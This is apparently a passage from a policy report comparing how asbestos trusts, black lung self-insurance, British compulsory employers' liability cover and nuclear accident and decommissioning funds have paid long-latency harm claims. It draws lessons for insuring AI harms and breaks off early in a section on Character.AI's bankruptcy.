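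Some cases were dishonest. *Section 524(g) Asbestos Trusts* (2008), by Shelley, Cohn and Arnold, described a suit against the tobacco company Lorillard in which the plaintiff's side had given contradictory exposure histories to several trusts and to the court. In 2014 a bankruptcy judge found that lawyers suing Garlock, a maker of gaskets, had withheld evidence of their clients' exposure to other companies' products. He estimated Garlock's mesothelioma liability at $125 million, while the claimants' experts had estimated almost $1.3 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *EnPro’s Garlock Wins Trial on Asbestos Liability; Judge Hits Claimants’ Lawyers* (2014). Withholding that evidence would have inflated what Garlock paid in court, but the same clients' claims against the trusts may have been accurate.

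Concern about who controls the trusts is fair, because committees of claimants' lawyers must approve major changes and RAND found that one law firm was represented at 15 of the 26 trusts. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Dubious Distribution* summary puts spending on verification at 2.5 cents per dollar. However, GAO found that nearly all the trusts' rules provided for audits. One trust told GAO that an outside audit had found sufficient medical and exposure evidence for every claim in a random sample, though this is only the trust's account of its own audit.

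A rough calculation helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the trusts had refused every claim for a disease other than cancer. The money saved is an upper limit on what stricter checks of those claims could save, though refusing them all would have been unjust, since severe asbestosis can kill. RAND found that such claims took 37% of payments in 2007 and 2008 at ten trusts that published the figures. Scarcella and Kelso put the share across the trusts at 22% since 2004. If all that money had gone to cancer victims, a trust paying them 25% of the value of their claims could have paid 40% on RAND's figure, or 32% on Scarcella and Kelso's. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but victims would still receive far less than full payment.

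The Manville trust could not have paid cancer victims in full even if nobody else had claimed. By 2005 it had received roughly 100,000 American cancer claims. Its 1995 schedule valued mesothelioma at $200,000 and lung cancer at $60,000 or $90,000, depending on the evidence. Even at an average of $60,000, the cancer claims would have cost about $6 billion. The trust had started with about $2.2 billion and earned at least $2.9 billion more from investments. More cancers were also still to come over the following decades. Some of the cancer claims may have been false, but a very large share would have had to be false for the trust to have had enough money.

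Weak checks therefore help explain the sudden cuts, but payments could never have been generous because there was too little money. Poor investment does not seem to be the cause, at least at Manville, where the trust had more than doubled its original funds.

The question may soon be harder for researchers to settle. Several trusts adopted a policy of deleting claim data more than a year old, according to Bloomberg Law's *Asbestos Settlement Trusts Must Face Suit Over Data Retention* (2025). Johnson & Johnson, Dow Chemical and other defendants went to court to preserve the records. Law360's *Del. Supreme Court Ends J&J Bid To Preserve Asbestos Data* reported that the Delaware Supreme Court ended their attempt in July 2026. The companies wanted the data for their own defence, but it would also be useful to anyone designing a fund for another slow-emerging harm.

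### Solvent companies in bankruptcy court

In recent years some companies that can pay their asbestos claims have also turned to bankruptcy, using a method lawyers call the Texas two-step. The company splits itself under a Texas law, so that one new company gets the business and the other gets the asbestos claims. The company with the claims then files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits, while the business carries on as before. Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper and building products, was the first to try it, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Two-Step’ Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026). In 2017 it placed its claims in a subsidiary called Bestwall, which soon filed for bankruptcy.

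Bestwall was still in bankruptcy nearly nine years after it filed. Mesothelioma usually kills within two years of diagnosis, so almost everyone who had the disease when Bestwall filed has probably died without being able to take the company to trial. Weston (2026) reported in *The asbestos Texas two-step* that tens of thousands of cancer claims remained frozen in North Carolina, where Bestwall and companies that copied its method had filed.

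Asbestos claimants have repeatedly failed to end Bestwall's bankruptcy. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that courts have jurisdiction over a solvent company's bankruptcy. The full court then voted eight to six against reconsidering the ruling, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Asked To Review Bestwall’s Texas Two Step*. When the claimants petitioned the Supreme Court, two Democratic senators and one Republican filed a brief. The justices refused to hear the case on 1 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026). The refusal sets no national rule, and in 2023 a different appeals court dismissed a similar filing by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary because it was not in financial distress.

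The two sides in the Bestwall case have since begun to negotiate. On 24 August 2026 the court paused parts of the case and ordered the parties to try to file the terms of an agreed plan by 1 December, according to ElevenFlo (2026), a bankruptcy-tracking service. Mealey's (2026) reported that in October the appeals court was still considering whether a lawsuit could go ahead in the meantime.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies file for bankruptcy early, because if they wait until juries have taken most of their money, people who fall ill later get very little, as Manville's victims did. A solvent company could fund a trust that pays everyone in full. Garlock eventually agreed to contribute about $480 million, almost four times the judge's estimate of its mesothelioma liability. But Bestwall's case shows that early filing can delay payment when the company has little reason to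 hurry. In February 2026 its claimants told the court that it had shown "zero interest" in a plan that would pay them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026).

The split resembles Peabody's transfer of its miners' healthcare obligations to Patriot Coal, except that Georgia-Pacific signed a funding agreement promising to cover asbestos costs that Bestwall could not. Such a promise can help a company defend the split against a charge that it moved assets out of creditors' reach, according to *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value to Counter* from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). But for the people who will fall ill in the 2030s and 2040s, the agreement is much like a coal company's self-bond. Unless a bankruptcy plan replaces it with money in a trust, its value depends on Georgia-Pacific's finances when they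 claim.

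## Compulsory insurance for miners' black lung and British mesothelioma

American law required coal operators to arrange cover for black lung, but it did not require asbestos manufacturers to insure against the diseases their products caused. British employers had to arrange cover for any injury or illness their workers suffered through work, including mesothelioma. Both mandates are about half a century old, so people exposed after they began have had time to fall ill. These laws are the closest available tests of compulsory insurance for harm that appears decades later.

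### Who pays for black lung

Black lung is an incurable and sometimes fatal disease that miners get from breathing coal dust, and a miner may claim many years after leaving the industry. The federal programme, which began in 1969, pays miners who are totally disabled by the disease. The operator that most recently employed the miner for at least a year generally has to pay. If that operator cannot pay, the previous one must. This rule avoids disputes over which operator's dust caused the disease.

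The benefits are modest. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) reports annual payments of $9,523 for a miner without dependents and up to $19,045 for one with three or more, plus medical care for the lungs. Forty percent of approved claims went to appeal between 2013 and 2024, generally because the mine operator objected. A federal fund usually pays the miner during an appeal, so a long dispute does not leave a sick person without income.

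Every coal mine operator must either buy commercial insurance or get the Labor Department's approval to self-insure, which requires posting some collateral. If no operator can pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund does. A tax on coal finances the fund, at $1.10 a ton for coal from underground mines and $0.55 a ton for surface coal, capped at 4.4% of the price.

Congress meant the fund to be the payer of last resort, behind the companies and their insurers. In fiscal 2025 the fund paid 8,939 beneficiaries, about 57% of the total, and operators paid the other 6,767, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification, Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*. One reason the fund pays so many is that some operators went bankrupt, and another is that some miners' work histories are too unclear to identify an employer.

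### What self-insured companies had set aside

GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) examined eight coal companies that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. Two had commercial insurance, and their bankruptcies cost the fund nothing because federal law keeps the insurer liable when the operator becomes insolvent. The other six had self-insured. For three of them, Arch, Peabody and Walter Energy, the reorganised company or a buyer took over the benefits. The remaining three left the fund with an estimated $865 million in liabilities.

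| Company | Collateral held | Liability passed to the fund | Collateral as a share of liability | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million | 2.4% | 1,839 |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 0.3% | 490 |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 6.5% | 993 |
| Total | $27.4 million | $865 million | 3.2% | 3,322 |

The liability comes to about $260,000 per beneficiary, because even a small monthly benefit becomes expensive when it lasts for years and includes medical care. The department had also badly underestimated the liability. In June 2019 it estimated $313 million to $325 million for the same three bankruptcies. Seven months later its estimate had more than doubled, because more claims were succeeding, medical costs had risen, the department had changed its discount rates, and the earlier estimate for Patriot had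 left out future claims.

The collateral was small mainly because of the formula. The department asked a company for three years of its current benefit payments if its net worth was at least $1 billion, five years if it was between $500 million and $1 billion, and ten years if it was smaller. The department did not routinely count miners who had breathed the dust but had not yet claimed, so a company could have thousands of future claimants and post almost nothing for them.

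The department then seldom checked whether the amount was still right. Of the 22 operators self-insuring during GAO's study, ten were last reviewed in 2003 or earlier, and one had not been reviewed since 1988. Twelve of the 22 had no estimate of their total liability. Another had posted $2.5 million against an estimated liability of $206 million. At times only three employees handled these reviews.

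When officials did spot a problem, they struggled to act on it. In 2001 they told James River to post another $5 million. It never did, but the department let it keep self-insuring until it went bankrupt in 2014. In August 2014 they told Patriot to raise its collateral from $15 million to $80 million, but Patriot appealed and was bankrupt nine months later. In 2015 staff recommended ending Murray Energy's self-insurance. Murray also appealed, and its appeal was still pending when it went bankrupt four years later.

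The department could collect little after a bankruptcy, when its claim ranked with ordinary debts. It recovered about $400,000 from James River and $7.4 million from Alpha. As part of the Alpha settlement, it agreed to let the company self-insure again.

### What commercial insurers did differently

The insurers who spoke to GAO said they inspected every coal mine before covering it and looked at its ventilation plans and dust samples. In Shavell's theory, insurance needs this kind of scrutiny to make companies careful. The insurers still found black lung hard to price because the disease takes a long time to appear, Congress can change who qualifies, miners can refile claims indefinitely, and insurers cannot close a case with a settlement. Some insurers' own reinsurance excluded occupational disease.

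Insurers still sold the cover, and nine of them issued about 90% of the policies from 2016 to 2018. Eight of the nine had a financial strength rating of at least A-minus. Insurers will therefore cover a disease with a long latency if the law creates steady demand and the disease is familiar. But two bankruptcies are too few to show that commercial cover is always reliable, and the department did not check whether operators kept their policies in force. One large operator had inadvertently left its Texas mines without adequate cover.

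### The fight over collateral

Since 2019 the department has changed its mind several times about how much a self-insured operator must secure.

| Date | Security required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2019 | Usually three to ten years of current payments | The three failed companies had secured about 3% of their liabilities |
| July 2019 | 15%, 45% or 90% of present and future liabilities, depending on risk | The department soon decided to raise the percentages |
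| December 2020 | 70%, 85% or 100%, depending on risk | The next administration withdrew the guidance in February 2021 |
| December 2024 | 100% for every operator | The rule took effect in January 2025, but the department may not have enforced it |
| July 2026 (proposed) | As little as 10% for the strongest companies | The comment period closed on 28 September 2026 |

In early 2020 the department asked operators for another $251 million. It collected $65 million, according to Scott and Omar, two Democratic members of Congress who oversee the programme. Seven operators appealed, but there was no procedure for deciding appeals. Five more operators had become insolvent by late 2021, and officials expected at least two of them to leave the fund with another $61 million in liabilities.

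The Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2024), the rule requiring 100% security, explains why officials stopped grading companies by risk. Their financial measures had not consistently predicted which operators would get into trouble, and quarterly monitoring was a heavy burden. If every company secures its whole liability, the regulator no longer needs to predict which will fail. The first draft required 120%, in case estimates proved too low. Operators said this would cost too much, so the department dropped the extra 20% and let them post the security in instalments over a year.

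Their complaint about cost has some merit. The department expected surety premiums of 2% to 12% of the amount secured, whereas Boyd found that environmental bonds cost about 1% to 1.5% in the 1990s. On Alpha's $494 million, premiums would have been between $10 million and $59 million. Financially strong operators also objected to being treated like weak ones. But operators could buy commercial insurance if they thought bonds were too expensive, and none of the companies that complained gave the department a quote from a surety.

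In November 2025 Scott and Omar wrote to the Labor Secretary that several people had told their staff the department would not enforce the rule. The official application forms still followed the old system. In a second letter, in March 2026, Scott and Omar said the department had replied only by pointing to its plan to explore alternatives. In July the Department of Labor published an alternative, *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026), which is still a proposal.

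Under this proposal, security would again depend on a score for each company's finances. *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026) sets out the objections of two Appalachian groups. The best-scoring companies would secure only 10% of their liabilities, and operators would have up to three years to post the money. Ten percent of Alpha's liability would have been about $49 million, four times what the department held, but would still have left $445 million unsecured. The department would have to demand more as a company weakened, as it tried to do with Patriot.

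### A fund that borrows to pay its interest

The trust fund owed the Treasury about $6.9 billion at the end of September 2024, according to its accounts, *Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (2024). That is slightly more than the $6.5 billion of debt that Congress refinanced in 2008, when it forgave the other $6.4 billion.

Much of the fund's debt seems to be the cost of the early claims, with interest added year after year. Benefits have exceeded the fund's revenue in only two years since 1989, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report March 2026* (2026). In fiscal 2024 the coal tax raised $243 million and interest cost $323 million. Without the interest, the fund would have had a surplus of about $66 million. Bankrupt operators are not the main cause, since the $865 million is about an eighth of the debt and most of it will fall due over future decades.

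That surplus is disappearing as Americans burn less coal. For fiscal 2027 the Department of Labor expects the fund's receipts to cover its administrative costs and 44% of benefits, but none of the interest. The fund will need about $4.2 billion in short-term loans, including $3.8 billion to repay the previous year's loans.

Dust limits cut the prevalence of black lung among long-serving miners from about 30% to 5% by the late 1990s. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026) reports from new federal research that prevalence has since reached 32% among veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia, the highest since 1978. The main reason for the rise is silica, which miners breathe when they cut through sandstone to reach thin seams. An actuary in 1999 would reasonably have expected claims to keep falling. Insurers can misjudge future claims even for a familiar disease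 when the work that causes it changes, and AI products change much faster than mining does.

The arrangement has worked better for sick miners, though, than its accounts suggest. Those whose employers went bankrupt still receive their benefits, because the Treasury lends the fund whatever it needs. But the collateral failed to keep the cost with the companies that caused the harm.

### Why a British policy from 1975 can still pay

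Britain gave private employers less choice. The Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969, in force from January 1972, requires them to buy cover from an authorised insurer for injury and disease that their employees suffer through work. The exemptions are mainly for public bodies and some family businesses, and a large private company cannot gain one by proving it is wealthy.

A man who fitted asbestos insulation in a shipyard from 1973 to 1976 might not learn until 2016 that he had mesothelioma. As with any occurrence policy, the insurers that covered the yard in those years would be liable for his claim, even if the yard had closed in the 1980s.

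Some insurers disputed this. Certain policies covered disease "sustained" or "contracted" during the policy period, and the insurers argued that nobody sustains mesothelioma until a tumour develops. That would have moved the claim to a year when the yard no longer existed and had no insurance. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected the argument in a group of cases known as the trigger litigation, holding that, for these policies, a worker sustains the disease when he or she is exposed to the asbestos that causes it. American courts had split three ways on a similar question about manufacturers' policies.

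Several other rules help victims claim on old insurance policies. English courts will hold any employer that negligently exposed a mesothelioma victim to asbestos liable for the whole loss, even if the victim worked for several employers and nobody can tell whose asbestos caused the tumour. Victims have three years to sue from when they learn of the disease, and ordinary negligence claims for personal injury have no final deadline that runs from the exposure. If the employer is insolvent, victims can claim against its insurer. Since 2016 they have been able to do so without first having a court restore a dissolved company to the register.

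Inflation has eroded the value of this cover less than one might expect. The law set the minimum for each occurrence at £2 million, later raised to £5 million, and one mesothelioma victim normally receives far less than that. A policy written for a much smaller sum would be nearly useless by now.

### Lost policies and failed insurers

The Act made employers buy insurance, but it created no central record of who had insured whom. Companies closed and threw away their files, insurers merged, and some insurers kept poor archives. Regulations made in 1998 first required employers to keep their insurance certificates for forty years, and the government dropped that requirement in 2008. People dying of mesothelioma might therefore know exactly where they had breathed asbestos but have no way to find the employer's insurer.

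From 1999 insurers searched their records under a voluntary code, but about half of the searches were still failing a decade later. In 2011 the industry opened the Employers' Liability Tracing Office, which runs a searchable database. Regulators required insurers to list new and renewed policies from that April, and older policies once somebody had claimed on them. Searches have succeeded more often since then. The database cannot recover a policy from 1974 if all records of it have been lost, so it will be most useful for people who are exposed to hazards now and fall ill in the 2040s or 2050s.

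Some insurers failed too. Chester Street, which had covered shipbuilders and heavy engineering firms under the name Iron Trades, collapsed in 2001 with large asbestos liabilities. Britain's guarantee scheme for customers of failed financial firms, now the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, pays claims under compulsory employers' liability insurance in full. It generally pays 90% for exposure before the insurance became compulsory in 1972. Current insurers fund these payments through levies.

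Some people with mesothelioma could still find neither a solvent employer nor an insurer to claim against. Ministers expected about 300 such cases a year, roughly one in eight of the 2,500 people then dying of the disease annually in Britain. The Mesothelioma Act 2014 set up a payment scheme for them, funded by a levy on companies that currently sell employers' liability insurance, in proportion to their market share. The first year's levy was about £32 million.

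The payment depends on age and is based on average civil compensation. The government first planned to pay 70% of that average, conceded 75% while the bill was before Parliament, started the scheme at 80%, and raised the rate to 100% for people diagnosed from 10 February 2015. Payments at the full rate then ranged from about £87,000 for someone aged 90 or over to about £271,000 for someone aged 40 or under. At 80%, ministers expected an average payment of about £123,000, which implies average civil damages of about £154,000. Since then the scheme has typically paid between 200 and 300 people a year, at an average of roughly £140,000.

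Although the scheme matches the average award, it pays everyone of the same age the same sum, so a 50-year-old with high earnings and young children could win much more in court. The scheme is still generous compared with the American asbestos trusts, where the median standard payment for mesothelioma was $27,000, although Americans can claim from several trusts.

The scheme excludes anyone diagnosed before 25 July 2012, when the government announced it, and it doesn't cover asbestosis or lung cancer. Its funding is also arguably unfair, because an insurer that entered the market in 2010 must help pay for policies that others sold and lost track of. Insurers can pass the levy on to today's employers, most of whom never used asbestos. The best defence of the levy is the practical one that a small charge on such a large, permanent market raises enough money. A levy on AI insurers would have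 no such base until many companies were buying AI cover.

### The two mandates compared

The American law let coal companies insure themselves by promising to pay claims, and officials required collateral for only a small part of what the companies promised. American taxpayers are still lending money to the black lung fund. Britain put the risk on insurers, which regulators supervise for solvency and which mostly outlived the employers they covered. The worst problem in Britain was poor record-keeping, which the insurance industry could afford to fix later.

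British insurers did not foresee the scale of asbestos disease when they set premiums in the 1970s. They could absorb much of the loss because they sold employers' liability cover across the whole economy, along with many other kinds of insurance. An insurer that covered only AI companies would be in a weaker position, closer to that of a surety whose clients are all coal companies. British insurers also could not remove disease from the compulsory cover once they understood the danger. An AI mandate that let insurers exclude psychological injury, or sell only claims-made policies, would lose most of the features that made the British mandate work.

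Both systems also cover harms that are easier to prove. Doctors can see black lung on an X-ray, and asbestos causes most mesothelioma, but psychological harm from a chatbot has no such marker. Even the British levy scheme, which requires less proof than a court, covers only mesothelioma, the asbestos disease that is easiest to attribute.

A miner or shipyard worker knows where he worked, and government records can usually confirm it. American claims examiners request a miner's earnings history from the Social Security Administration. No government agency keeps a similar history of a child's conversations with companion apps, and a rejected loan applicant may never learn that a model was involved. The developer may hold the only logs, which can disappear when the company closes.

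Lawmakers could fix part of this cheaply by acting early. Britain waited 39 years after its mandate took effect before requiring a searchable register of policies. A register of AI products, their developers and their insurers could start the day a mandate takes effect, while every company on it still exists.

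## Nuclear accident cover and decommissioning funds

American nuclear power stations have two separate systems of financial assurance. One compensates the public after an accident, and the other pays to dismantle a reactor after it closes. The dismantling funds have been tested far more in practice, but people who cite nuclear power as a model for AI usually mean the accident cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), for example, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines.

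### Three layers of accident cover

In the 1950s electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could cost far more than any insurer would cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required $60 million of private insurance, promised another $500 million of public money, and capped liability for one accident at the total of $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how Congress then phased out the public money. In 1975 Congress began to replace it with charges that reactor owners would pay after an accident. By November 1982 there were enough large reactors for the charges and the private insurance to reach $560 million without public money.

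The current sums come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site | Has covered every claim so far |
| Charge after an accident | The owners of 95 reactors | About $15.8 billion | Never used |
| Congress | Not decided | No fixed sum | Never used |

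The first layer is ordinary insurance in most respects. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025. Accidents are too rare for insurers to calculate premiums from past losses, so they judge the risk from a reactor's size, location and operating record. About three-quarters of each premium goes into a reserve for claims, and after ten years the insurers refund part of what the industry's claims have not used. Trout concludes that insurers successfully price the nuclear risk they bear, but adds that policy limits protect them from a true catastrophe. The $500 million is a single limit for the whole life of a site, according to *Insurance*, a web page published by the pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Each claim reduces the amount left for later ones unless the pool chooses to restore the limit, as it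 generally has.

The second layer contains no money until an accident happens. Each owner must then pay up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that is not enough. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If some owners defaulted, the insurance pool would advance only $30 million for one accident, although the NRC could guarantee the payments and take a claim on the defaulting owner's plant.

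This makes the second layer more like a group of self-bonds than a trust fund. It is stronger than a single self-bond because many owners would have to fail before most of the money was lost. But a bad accident could hurt them all at once. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time. If the United States did the same, owners would lose their reactor income just as the charges fell due. The layer also shrinks as reactors close, much as West Virginia's bond pool shrinks with coal production.

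If damage exceeds the cap, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". It does not specify where the money would come from, though it leaves Congress free to tax reactor owners. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the second layer, and the government still covers damage above their insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

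### Claims for cancers that appear late

The Act channels liability to the reactor's operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident, a victim can claim from the operator without working out who made the valve, because the operator's cover also protects its suppliers. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so this is the only insurance that will pay.

If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators and insurers also give up most of their legal defences. A victim then has to prove that the radiation caused their injury and loss, but not that anyone was careless. The NRC decided that even the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did not qualify.

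When the U.S. Congress introduced these waivers in 1966, it gave victims three years to sue after learning of their injury and its cause, with an outer limit of ten years after the accident. Many radiation cancers take longer than ten years to appear. Congress extended the outer limit to twenty years in 1975 and abolished it in 1988.

The insurance allows less time for claims than the law does. Once a site's policy ends, the insurers accept claims for only ten more years or, after an extraordinary occurrence, until twenty years from the accident. These limits seldom matter, because one continuous policy normally runs from a plant's opening until its dismantling is complete. Having a single policy also avoids the dispute, seen in asbestos cases, over which year's policy must pay. But if the policy had ended, a victim who fell ill 25 years after a disaster might still have the right to sue,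 although the insurers would no longer have to pay.

Proving the cause is harder. Suppose radiation raises the chance that 100,000 people will get cancer at some point from 40% to 42%. It causes about 2,000 extra cancers, but 42,000 of these people will get cancer in all, and the chance that the accident caused any particular case is only

2 ÷ 42 = 4.8%

A court that requires the accident to be the more likely cause would reject all 42,000 claims except those supported by other evidence. In 1990 a presidential commission thought existing law would defeat many deserving claims. It rejected small payments to everyone exposed, because people who never fell ill would receive money that those with cancer needed. It also rejected a general relaxation of the rules of proof, because reactor owners would have to pay for cancers they had not caused. The commission also considered paying victims in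 proportion to the probability that the accident had caused their illness. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but did not change the law.

If a court expects claims to exceed the cap, the plan for sharing out the money must reserve some for injuries discovered later. Combined payments to claimants cannot exceed 15% of the cap until the court approves a plan or finds that further payments would not prejudice a later plan. The Manville trust's early payments show why these precautions are sensible.

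### What the insurance has paid

Between 1957 and 2018 the insurers received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in damages and expenses, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. That is less than $9 million a year. Some of these claims fell under policies that the Act does not require.

Three Mile Island was the only major accident. The reactor partly melted down but had no detectable effects on anyone's health. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately and asked them to return what they did not spend, which some did. The insurers also compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The total cost was about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses such as lawyers.

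Cleaning up the plant itself cost about $973 million, which the Act did not cover. The NRC then began requiring separate insurance for such cleanups, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

The first layer has paid quickly after an accident that injured almost nobody. No accident has yet tested whether owners would pay the second layer's charges, or how a court would divide the money among thousands of people with cancer.

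The cost of a severe accident could easily exceed the cap. In reactor owners' own studies, the worst accidents modelled would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant. The damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The cap for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors, would be $47.8 billion.

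### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap spares reactor owners part of the cost of the worst accidents and so gives nuclear power an unfair advantage over other energy sources. Supporters reply that the system gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not, and has cost taxpayers very little.

The size of any subsidy depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. A $57 billion accident would exceed the $16.3 billion cap by about $41 billion. If American reactors together had one such accident every thousand years, the average uncovered loss would be $41 million a year, or roughly $430,000 per reactor. If they had one every hundred thousand years, it would be about $4,300 per reactor a year. There have been too few accidents to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

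The cap is clearly a subsidy compared with a rule that made owners insure against the whole loss. But victims may well be better off than under ordinary liability, because few owners could pay $57 billion, and without the Act the other owners would owe nothing. Shavell's point about weaker incentives still applies to any damage above the cap.

### Saving up to dismantle a reactor

Decommissioning means taking a reactor out of service and removing enough radioactive material for the NRC to end its licence. Since 1988 the NRC has required owners to show that they will have the money to do this. Most use a trust fund outside their control, which grows from contributions and investment returns over the reactor's life. Regulated electricity companies can collect the contributions from their customers.

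The NRC sets a minimum for each reactor with a formula:

minimum = base amount × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

The base amount depends on the reactor's type and size, and is $105 million for the largest reactors of the most common type. L, E and B are the ratios of current costs to 1986 costs for labour, energy and burying radioactive waste. For Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the minimum was $549 million at the end of 2024, so the weighted cost was a little over five times its 1986 level. The minimum must be adjusted every year, unlike the old minimum bonds for federal oil leases.

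Reactor owners must report on their decommissioning funds every two years, or every year if the reactor is within five years of closing, has already closed, or is involved in a merger. If a review finds a shortfall, the owner must correct it by the next report. The Labor Department supervised self-insured coal companies much less closely.

Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, reported that the decommissioning funds for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, and that none had a shortfall. The individual funding requirements in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* add up to about $57 billion. Funds for another 23 reactors in decommissioning held about $11.5 billion.

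Despite these totals, a fund that grows over decades holds little money at first. Vogtle 3, which began operating in 2023, had $38.6 million, or 7% of its required minimum. If the reactor had to close early, its owners would have to provide the rest.

The formula can also underestimate the cost of decommissioning. Kock acknowledges that it covers only the bulk of the actual cost. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the estimate specific to Unit 1 is $921 million, while the formula gives $550 million for Unit 2. The fund for Unit 1 should reach only $415 million by 2036, when the reactor is due to close. The NRC does not treat this as a shortfall, because it also counts later investment growth and allows up to sixty years for the work. At a real return of 2% a year, $415 million would take about forty years to grow to $921 million, provided nobody spent any of it. Whether the fund is large enough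 therefore depends heavily on the assumed return, as it does with the trust funds for treating mine water.

Six of the closed reactors had less money at the end of 2024 than their remaining work would cost, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2*. Three of them show how owners deal with a gap:

- **Three Mile Island 1** had $633 million for $892 million of work, but its schedule gave the fund until 2081 to grow.
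- **Fermi 1** in Michigan had $3.1 million for $27.5 million of work. Its owner, DTE Energy, covered the gap with a $35 million guarantee, which depends on the company's own finances.
- **Peach Bottom 1** in Pennsylvania had $179 million for $259 million of work, and its owner can charge electricity customers for the difference. The reactor had reported a $35 million shortfall several years earlier, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018), so the gap had more than doubled.

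Investment returns can change fund totals substantially. The funds for operating reactors held about $67 billion at the end of 2022, a poor year for markets, and $17 billion more two years later. Shortfalls can be temporary. Three Illinois reactors whose funds were below the required minimum in the 2015 review met it by 2017.

The NRC has supervised how owners spend decommissioning money less thoroughly than how they save it. In 2025 its inspector general recommended that the agency monitor spending more closely, adopt written procedures, and keep a master list of sites whose licences require owners to notify it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025).

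### Why this worked better than mine bonds

The NRC oversees 94 operating reactors, while coal regulators oversee more than 5,000 permits, so the NRC can review each decommissioning fund individually. It must also approve licence transfers, so an owner cannot pass a reactor to a company like Lexington Coal without the regulator knowing.

Many reactor owners have also had a steady income from customers who cannot easily switch suppliers, and state regulators let them add decommissioning costs to electricity bills. A coal company sells at the market price, so it cannot pass a shortfall on to its customers during a slump. Some reactors now sell power in competitive markets too, so this advantage is weaker than it was.

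The money is also in a trust, so an owner in financial trouble cannot use it to pay other debts, as it could with the assets behind a self-bond.

Finally, engineers know what decommissioning involves because they have dismantled reactors before, and they can revise an estimate as they learn more about a site. The funds are a limited guide to AI, however, because decommissioning is a known duty and most slow AI harms are uncertain liabilities. The accident cover does deal with uncertain liabilities, but its largest layers have never paid a claim.

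### Reactors and AI models compared

Insurers can inspect a reactor, which stays in one place known to the NRC, and consider how many people live nearby. An AI model can run in thousands of products at once, so there is no local population for insurers to count. If its developer has published the weights, nobody knows how many copies exist.

People usually notice a nuclear accident when it happens, and instruments can record how much radiation escapes, but a biased lending model might reject people unfairly for ten years before anyone checks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Suppose a companion chatbot harms a million children, and a law modelled on Price-Anderson applies. If a court treats all the injuries as one incident, the $16.3 billion comes to $16,300 per child. If it treats each child's injury as a separate incident,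 no single claim is large enough to reach the second layer.

Nuclear power has its own slow, unnoticed harms, and the Act treats their victims less well. Most claims have come from workers, or from neighbours who blame a plant's routine releases for illness or property damage, and the waivers do not apply to these cases. Most federal courts require such claimants to show exposure to radiation above the federal dose limits, and courts have also rejected claims for emotional distress without physical injury. If an AI law copied these rules, many people psychologically harmed by a chatbot would receive nothing.

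The second layer also depends on many companies sharing the cost. Charging $158 million for each of 95 reactors raises $15 billion. If only six AI developers belonged to such a scheme, each would have to pay $2.5 billion to raise the same amount, possibly after the accident had driven away their investors.

Reactor owners can pay into a decommissioning fund for forty years or more, but a company may replace an AI model within a year or two. To build a similar fund, the company would have to pay in most of the money while the model was on sale, long before anyone knew how much harm the model had done.

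## Character.AI: injury claims against a bankrupt AI company

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or user-invented personalities. In October 2026 it became the first large AI company to go bankrupt while facing injury claims. No law had required it to set money aside for those claims, so what victims receive depends mostly on ordinary bankruptcy law.

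### From a billion-dollar valuation to losses

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders.

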